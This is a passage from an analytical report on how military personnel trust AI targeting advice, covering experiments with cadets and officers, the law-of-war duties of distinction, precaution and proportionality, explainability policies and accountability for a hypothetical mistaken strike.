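Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested as when they read that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Neither factor had a significant effect on members of the public. The sentence about testing affected how cadets used the advice even though it explained nothing about any particular aircraft. It was useless in the experiment, because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others, but in a headquarters such a statement would usually be informative.

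### Trainee officers and labelled video

In a 2024 experiment in Canberra, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2026) had 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner with a remotely operated weapon in a simulation, with AI advice on the screen. The gunner was 500 metres away, protecting colleagues in an area where civilians also carried weapons, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

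Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by clicking a mouse. In half the clips a person came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the others a person walked past a colleague and produced a gun or a phone. Some clips had text labels like those that commercial object-recognition software adds, and some of these labels were wrong. The right decision was to shoot people who produced a weapon and hold fire on everyone else.

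The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels made no detectable difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that these trainees could see too well to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 others. The share of right decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but again neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect.

The experiment tested 27 people, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. In the blurred clips of a man in military clothing with a rifle, the estimated chance of a right decision was 90% with a correct label, 87% with a wrong one and 70% with none. Even the 17-percentage-point gap between a wrong label and no label was not statistically significant. It may be due to chance, or any label may have drawn attention to what the man was holding. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think labels help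 or harm, but it does not rule out either.

The trainees made plenty of mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. In clear footage, with the man in military clothing and a wrong label on the screen, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94% if he held the rifle and 32% if he held the camera, which had an unusual shape. In blurred footage, the chances were 87% and 20%. The right decision about the camera was to hold fire, so these estimates mean the trainees shot most of the men who carried it.

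Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They report that in clear footage trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. These figures conflict with the results for the camera and with the overall score. Half of the clips showed a weapon, so the overall score should be the average of the two figures, 82.5%, but it was 77.6%. The figures make more sense if 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right, but only 68.9% of their decisions to shoot. On that reading, the trainees fired in about two thirds of the clips and were too ready to shoot unarmed people. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce this problem.

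In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same work, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest why. They told the trainees beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore all of them. People also tend to prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a wrong one. The trainees remained confident even in mistaken decisions, more so with blurred footage than with clear footage.

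In the blurred clips, trainees said in 24.5% of their responses to correct labels that the label had affected their decision negatively, and in 22.1% of their responses to wrong labels that the effect had been positive. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think these trainees had misread the scene and rated the label by whether it agreed with them. Judging a second opinion this way is a poor use of it, but it is hard to do better when the label comes without an explanation.

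A label gives the software's conclusion without the evidence for it or the chance that it is wrong, so it is not an explanation. A trainee who thinks he sees a rifle, but reads that the man is unarmed, has to decide whether to trust his own eyes or the software. An enlarged picture of the camera lens, or a photograph of the same model, might resolve his doubt within the 20 seconds, but nobody tested this. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that later experiments display the software's confidence and make the software right about 80% of the time, so that trainees have more realistic advice to trust or distrust.

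### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The largest experiment on soldiers did add explanations. *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because AI has limits and nobody may be accountable for it, according to the University of Haifa's description of the plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

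*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

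The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), attributes the change to "explainable AI" features, which it says led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. A reader commented below the abstract that the second experiment showed three points of source data with each strike. If so, the participants saw some of the evidence about the target but did not learn how the software had weighed it.

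*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) distinguishes explanations, which give insight into a recommendation, from information about the situation, which supports the user's own judgement. The source data behind a recommendation could do both. An officer might approve a strike because the data makes the software seem more reliable, or because three reports of a launcher are convincing in themselves. In the second case, the army might get the same benefit by showing the reports without a recommendation.

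The choice of source data matters too. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which inform a decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide people towards a choice that someone has already made. Showing officers three reports that all support a strike would be prescriptive in practice, even if each report was accurate. Officers would also need to see any report that counts against the strike.

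Neither Shereshevsky's account nor the abstract gives the size of the gap or mentions the researchers checking each approval against a correct answer. Both describe people's willingness to approve, which shows whether they accepted the information but not whether they judged it well.

Suppose a careful commander would approve 60 of 100 proposed strikes. Officers approve 80 when human analysts supply the information and 70 when software does. They seem averse to the software, yet at least ten of the approvals based on its information are wrong. If the designers then add source data and approvals of the software's strikes rise to 80, the gap closes but the officers' decisions get worse, because at least 20 of those approvals are now wrong. The gap would also close if the extra data made officers more careful about the human analysts' strikes and approvals of those fell to 70, but in that case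 their decisions would improve.

As the same example shows, a preference for human analysts is not evidence against automation bias in the ordinary sense. People can scrutinise software slightly more than human analysts and still scrutinise both too little. The comparison does count against the narrower claim that people defer to targeting software so much that their own judgement is little more than a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky says legal and ethical scholars often repeat this claim without evidence.

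These participants may not have been wrong to prefer humans. "Aversion" is a mistake only if the software is at least as good as the intelligence officers. If the officers were more accurate, or better at noticing civilians, a commander should demand more from the software before a strike that could kill many people.

The reader's comment suggests that only the second experiment included the added data. If so, comparing the two experiments also gives weaker evidence than a comparison within one, because the people or scenarios might have differed in other ways. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations and urges caution. The same comment lists personal factors associated with more approvals, including vengefulness towards the enemy and conservative politics. Explaining the software's output would not obviously reduce the influence of these factors.

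A follow-up study could settle most of this by including some strikes that officers ought to refuse. For example, the source data might show that a supposed launcher is irrigation equipment that has been in the same field since spring. If officers who saw the data approved fewer of these strikes and more of the sound ones, the data would have improved their judgement. If they approved more of both, the data would have made the software more persuasive.

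### Uncertainty, types of explanation and older work

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats the system's confidence in its outputs as a significant part of situation awareness, but designers still have to get people to read it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compares two ways of showing target-recognition software's confidence about each object on a military map. One design printed the probability in a label beside the object, and the other showed a dot that users had to move the cursor over to see the probability. The researchers simulated an operation and paused it at decision points to test what users knew.

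Users had the best situation awareness with the printed labels, which ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. This fits Kornowicz's finding that many people do not always open evidence they have to request. The sample was small, and the result concerns what users knew, so it does not establish that they chose better targets. Labels might also make a map harder to read than dots would if it shows two hundred of them.

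In the abstract of a study on military logistics, Pokorny describes a test of three types of explanation on 135 professionals from France, India, Japan and the United States. They used a prototype that predicts supply risks, and saw either SHAP credits, counterfactuals or confidence intervals in a simulated setting that was permissive, degraded or contested. Participants' trust best matched the system's reliability with SHAP credits in contested settings and with counterfactuals in permissive ones. But the setting affected this match much more than the type of explanation, which mainly affected participants' satisfaction.

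The experiment had nine combinations of explanation and setting, with only about 15 people in each group, so its findings about which type of explanation works best in each setting are tentative and need retesting. Because every group received an explanation, the experiment can rank the three types but can't show that any of them is better than none. In a 12-week field study with 45 people, trust grew fastest with counterfactuals, which is a benefit only if the software deserved the extra trust.

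Earlier US studies compared advice with and without explanations. In both the convoy simulation by Chen's team and DARPA's user studies, explanations helped only in some conditions. The software was older and simpler, but the researchers measured whether people did better, which is a more useful outcome than approval or trust.

The meta-analysis of civilian tasks mentioned earlier found no significant overall benefit from explanations, but they could still help in some tasks and harm in others. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues, as its title indicates, that they help in some conditions. There are too few experiments with soldiers to calculate even an average effect.

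| Study | Task | Participants | Explanation | Outcome | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Identify aircraft as friendly or hostile | 236 US cadets, 702 members of the public | None, only a statement about testing | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often | The groups took part three years apart; the aversion figure probably includes cases of agreement |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire | 81 Australian trainee officers | None, only labels | Labels had no detectable effect | Small groups; trainees knew that labels could be wrong |
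| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve or refuse a strike | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More detailed information about the strike | The preference for human analysts disappeared | Approval does not show accuracy |
| *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* | Follow a simulated operation on a map | A small number of users | Probability for each target | Printed labels gave the best awareness | Only two designs |
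| Pokorny | Use predictions of supply risk | 135 logistics professionals, 45 more in the field | SHAP credits, counterfactuals or confidence intervals | The best type depended on the setting | No group without an explanation |

### Why some studies find deference and others distrust

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The Israeli experiment compares AI with human analysts, the West Point experiment compares a person's answers before and after advice, and the Australian one compares screens with and without labels. An officer could prefer human analysts to software and still follow the software's wrong advice too often.

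People also defer less when they can see the evidence for themselves. The Australian trainees were watching the man with the camera, so they relied on what they saw. People may defer more when the evidence is a set of phone records, though none of these experiments tested this.

The software's track record is probably more important. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. In the West Point experiment, about half of the advice was wrong, and the Australian trainees saw wrong labels within minutes. An army would not buy software that inaccurate, and the trainees would have had little reason for the distrust they described if the system had nearly always been right. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how much soldiers would come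 to defer to an accurate system.

The order of events probably has a similar effect. West Point cadets had to answer before they saw the advice, but a targeting officer usually sees the software's label first.

Knowledge of AI could also matter. In an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias varies with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident. West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and were both more enthusiastic and more worried about it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. However, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the combined sample, so knowledge alone does not explain the cadets' result.

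The consequences of doing nothing also affect how people respond to advice. In the Israeli experiment, accepting the advice meant approving an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, so an officer who doubts the software may feel safer refusing, especially when many civilians could die. An air-defence crew, however, could die if it ignores a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues treat the USS *Vincennes*'s downing of an airliner as a case of harmful distrust. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew rejected its output. Wood blamed the same disaster on poor teamwork. Both views are compatible with the crew having a correct identification available and acting on a wrong one.

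These differences determine what an explanation should do. If officers are too distrustful, source data that increase acceptance will probably improve their decisions. If they already approve nearly everything, the same data may give them one more reason to approve, and they need information that makes errors easier to notice. Before an army can choose which explanations to provide, it has to measure whether its own users, working with its own software, trust the advice too little or too much.

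Participants in these experiments were not tired, had no quota of targets and did not fear a superior's reaction, and they knew that researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decision, not an individual's bias. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this, so Kahn and colleagues suggest testing whole teams in the laboratory instead.

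## Who is responsible in law when an explained decision goes wrong?

If an officer follows wrong advice and a strike kills civilians, there are several kinds of legal responsibility to consider, all distinct from moral blame. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if none of its soldiers committed a crime, and a commander can lose their post without having broken the law of war. An explanation on the officer's screen affects each kind of responsibility differently.

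### What an attacker must know

International humanitarian law places three main duties on people who plan or approve attacks. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in detail. The United States and Israel have not joined this treaty, but its core rules bind them as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An officer who wants to strike what looks like a rocket launcher therefore needs to know that it is one, and who the people beside it are. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so the officer may also need to know what those people are doing.

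The rule of precaution requires planners to do "everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. To meet these duties, they need to know which other sources they could check, how long a check would take and what other weapons they have.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander needs an estimate of deaths, injuries and damage, including foreseeable later effects such as the loss of a village's water pump. The commander also needs to know what destroying the launcher would achieve. Proportionality depends on the information reasonably available before the attack, not on the outcome.

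None of these rules mentions software or explanations. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI. Commanders have long acted on radar readings and informers' tips without knowing exactly how the radar or the informer arrived at them. They need sufficient grounds for the decision, and an explanation of the software is only one possible source of them.

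A good overall accuracy record is often not enough to justify an attack. Suppose the software labels 95% of launchers correctly and mistakes 5% of irrigation rigs for launchers. In a farming district with two launchers and 100 rigs, it will list about seven vehicles as launchers, about five of which will be rigs. An officer who relied on the 95% figure would be wrong about most of the list. The law sets no minimum accuracy for such software, so the legal test is whether a reasonable commander would have attacked on that evidence.

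If the officer can see the launch tubes clearly on video, the video gives grounds for the attack, and how the software found the vehicle hardly matters. But if software nominated a person as a target from phone records, an explanation may be the only feasible way to verify the target, and without one the officer may have to refuse. An explanation that the system displays also becomes part of the information available to the officer. An officer who had time to read a warning and ignored it will find it harder to argue that the mistake was reasonable.

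The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock goes further, arguing that a commander who uses such software to assess proportionality needs at least a basic understanding of how it works, an explanation of why it produced the particular output, and a justification of how the staff used it. Woodcock does not ask for a complete technical account. The requirement to explain the output is an interpretation of the law, not a rule that states have agreed to, and it is most persuasive when the commander has no independent evidence.

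### Can software advise that an attack is proportionate?

Woodcock's main argument concerns software that would itself judge proportionality. In law, proportionality is a standard, like "drive with reasonable care", rather than a rule, like a speed limit. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and two reasonable commanders may disagree about whether the harm is excessive.

Woodcock gives three reasons why machine learning is unsuited to that judgement. It compares each attack with patterns in its training data, whereas the law requires the commander to judge each one on its own circumstances. It works with quantities, but nobody can measure excessiveness. It also cannot value human life, which the commander must do. A commander who adopted the software's verdict would therefore not be doing the weighing that the law requires, even if the verdict looked sensible.

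A score of "0.87 proportionate" would, at best, predict how often earlier commanders or lawyers would have approved a similar attack. Engineers can check scores for identifying launchers against what the vehicles turned out to be, but they could check proportionality scores only against what those people had decided. If those people had been too permissive, a perfectly calibrated system would be too permissive as well.

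The first of Woodcock's reasons has weakened since the argument appeared in 2023. A current language model can read the same intelligence summary as the commander and write a paragraph about the particular village. But this may make it easier for the software to displace the commander's reasoning, because the paragraph would look like the legal assessment the commander is supposed to make. The paragraph might also leave out what influenced the model's conclusion.

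Critics can reply that victims care about the result. If software led to fewer disproportionate attacks, it would seem perverse to forbid it because the reasoning was not human. States have not agreed that the law requires a human decision for each target. Woodcock answers that the law limits harm partly by requiring a certain quality of decision, so comparing only results leaves out part of what the law requires. If Woodcock is right, a commander could not lawfully adopt the software's verdict without weighing the harm, however good the explanation. If the critics are right, the explanation is useful mainly for finding errors.

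Armies already use software for the narrower task of estimating the damage an attack is likely to cause. The commander still does the weighing, but Woodcock warns that the estimate can shape it. Suppose five men are standing near the launcher, and the software counts four of them as combatants because of their age and the rifles they are carrying. The screen shows one expected civilian death. If the four are farmers guarding their animals, the commander has weighed one civilian death against the launcher when the true figure was five. An explanation of how the software classified the men could expose the mistake, so explanations have a clearer legal use here than in support of a verdict.

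### Official principles on explainability

Official policies contain more about understanding AI than the treaties do, though in loose terms. The US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, include "traceable" but not "explainable". The traceability principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding of the technology" and its methods to be "transparent and auditable". NATO's 2021 principle of explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent".

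The UK's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, comes closest to requiring explanations. It requires both a system and its outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in the means of achieving this. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes JSP 936, the British military's later rules on AI, which call for "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

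The 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross is that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Users might be able to explain a weapon's effects without following the software's calculations, and the proposed ban does not cover decision support. Klaus discusses decision support in *Transcending weapon systems*, a post written in a personal capacity for the organisation's blog, and warns that opacity can keep staff from finding and correcting mistakes.

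*Responsible by Design* (2025) is the report of GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. The commission's chair writes in the foreword that legal and ethical compliance must be "embedded from the earliest stages of AI development" and should support human decisions that take account of context. The commission addresses companies as well as states, which is useful because a commander cannot add a missing explanation during an operation.

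None of these texts is a treaty. The American and British policies bind people inside the two defence ministries, and a soldier who disobeys them may face discipline, but a victim's family could not normally sue for a breach. NATO's principles are political commitments, and the Red Cross and the commission can only make recommendations. The word "appropriate" also lets each army decide who must understand what, so an army could decide that twenty seconds per target is enough.

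### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", and interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive does not ban any weapon outright.

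The directive covers weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones that suggest targets to their operators. It is much less clear whether it applies to separate software that only produces a list for a headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also revoked the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new policy as a shift from governance first to adoption first. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask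 how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

The memorandum does not mention explainability. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and counts a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary. A commander could do all this without knowing why the system recommended a target. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum that covers the limits of AI. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for civil liberties and privacy, but the law of war is covered only by a general requirement to obey applicable laws.

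The commander's role may also be changing. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, describes a Bloomberg report on new US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but has not released. By this account, commanders would supervise AI-generated target recommendations and could veto them, sometimes within seconds, instead of approving each attack in advance. If that is accurate, the duty to call off an unlawful attack would become much more important in law. A commander can perform that duty only if the screen shows the problem while there is still time to veto.

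### A record is not a responsible person

Both the American and the NATO principles use "traceable", which people easily confuse with "accountable". Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from logs and data records, how a system reached an output. Accountability means that a particular human must answer for what happened.

Tracing how a decision was made is separate from establishing who is responsible for it. A log might record every input, score and click behind a strike while the operator, the commander and the software company each blame somebody else. Conversely, Filler notes that the US Navy may dismiss a captain whose ship collides with another through negligence, even if the captain was asleep at the time. The Navy does not have to trace the collision to something the captain did that night, because the captain was responsible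 for building a crew that could sail safely. This rule applies to command, however, and a criminal court would still need proof of the captain's own fault.

Filler also argues that AI can make responsibility clearer. People under stress have always made decisions that others cannot reconstruct, and their memories are poor evidence. Software can record what information was available and which options the staff rejected. This argument is strong on questions of fact. If an officer remembers a radar signal that the saved screen does not show, investigators should rely on the saved screen.

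A log of what the system displayed doesn't show what the officer read or thought. The log has to include the original explanation, because investigators who rerun the explanation software may get a different one. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP credits can change from run to run, and an update to the model could also change the result. The army that carried out the strike usually controls the log and may classify it.

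Hindsight can also make an investigation unfair. After a disaster, investigators know which one of fifty displayed warnings mattered, which the officer didn't know at the time. Gary Corn, a former US military lawyer, said in a story carried by ABC17 News that an investigation of a mistaken strike would ask whether the decision was reasonable. To answer fairly, investigators need to see all fifty warnings as the officer saw them.

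### One mistaken strike

Suppose software labels an irrigation rig as a rocket launcher with a confidence of 0.91. An operator has twenty seconds to check the label and passes it on. A commander approves a strike, which destroys the rig and kills two farm workers. The company that built the software knew from its own tests that the software sometimes mistakes rigs for launchers.

In the first version, the screen accurately shows that the label was based on a long boom, that no sensor picked up a radar signal, and that the training images included no farmland. In the second, it lists a radar signal as a reason for the label, but the signal came from the next valley and did not affect the label. In the third, it shows only the label and the score.

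| | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Had reason to doubt the label, so time and available actions become decisive | Has a good case for a reasonable mistake, unless other evidence contradicted the screen | Must show that other feasible checks took place |
| Commander | Must say why the missing signal and the farmland did not matter | May rely on the staff's report, unless similar errors were already known | Must justify attacking on a bare label |
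| Developer | Disclosed the weakness | Most exposed, especially if it knew that explanations could be false | Depends on the contract and on what it told the army |
| State | Answers for its forces | Answers for its forces, and for how it tested the explanations | Answers for its forces, and for fielding software they could not check |

The operator and the commander would probably not be guilty of a war crime in any of the three versions. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent for the crime of attacking civilians, and both believed the rig was a launcher. A genuine mistake of fact can exclude that intent even if it was careless. The statute also makes commanders criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and prevented, but this does not apply if the operator committed no crime.

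The explanation could matter more in military discipline, because an army can punish negligence. With the accurate explanation, investigators would ask why nobody followed up the missing radar signal. With the misleading one, they would ask whether a careful officer could have found out that the signal came from elsewhere.

The state's legal position changes least. In law, the acts of its armed forces are its own, so it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the operator. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the law of war. If it does not, a convincing but false explanation could make the mistake reasonable and leave the victims' families with no legal claim for the strike itself. They might still argue that the state took too few precautions when it tested and adopted the software. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions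 must also review new weapons for legality, though it is unsettled how far this duty covers decision-support software.

The developer's liability depends mainly on contracts and national law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A company that kept quiet about the rigs could therefore lose this protection, although foreign victims would face other obstacles in an American court. An accurate explanation on the operator's screen might help the company show that it gave a warning, but a clear warning to the Pentagon before the sale would be better evidence.

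Recent US policy also reduces what developers can control after a sale. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon now wants vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under the June memorandum, no company may be able to disable a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovered the problem with rigs after delivery could report it and offer a fix, but the government would decide whether to install the fix. If the government delayed, it should bear more of the responsibility for the next mistaken strike.

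### Do explanations move blame to the operator?

The written record is most damaging to the operator in the version with the accurate explanation, because the log shows that the software disclosed every relevant weakness and the operator passed the target on anyway. An army or a company could add explanations solely to create such a record, which would make the operator the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

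This would be unfair because the operator does not have time to read every explanation. If each one takes 45 seconds to read, checking twelve vehicles takes nine minutes, but the procedure allows four minutes. Nobody can know in advance which explanations to skip. Klaus expects fast software to make speed the norm, so staff who stop to check its results may face pressure or bullying from colleagues. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they lacked the knowledge or control to intervene, which pushes accountability further down the hierarchy.

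The law of war gives the operator some protection, because it requires only feasible precautions. It also places the duty to take them on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Whoever allotted twenty seconds to check each vehicle helped plan every attack that followed, and had weeks to ask whether anyone could verify a target that fast. Filler similarly argues that as people lose the ability to react during an attack, responsibility moves to those who write the rules of engagement and set the system's limits. An internal inquiry, however, may examine only the actions of the last person who clicked.

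Recording the operator's conditions along with the warning is better than removing the explanation, which would keep evidence against the operator out of the log but also remove a chance to save the farm workers. The log would include how long the explanation was on the screen, how long testers needed to read it, how many targets were waiting, which actions the operator could take, and who set the pace. If testers needed 45 seconds and every operator on the shift had 20, investigators have evidence against the procedure, and the officer who signed it has to answer for it.
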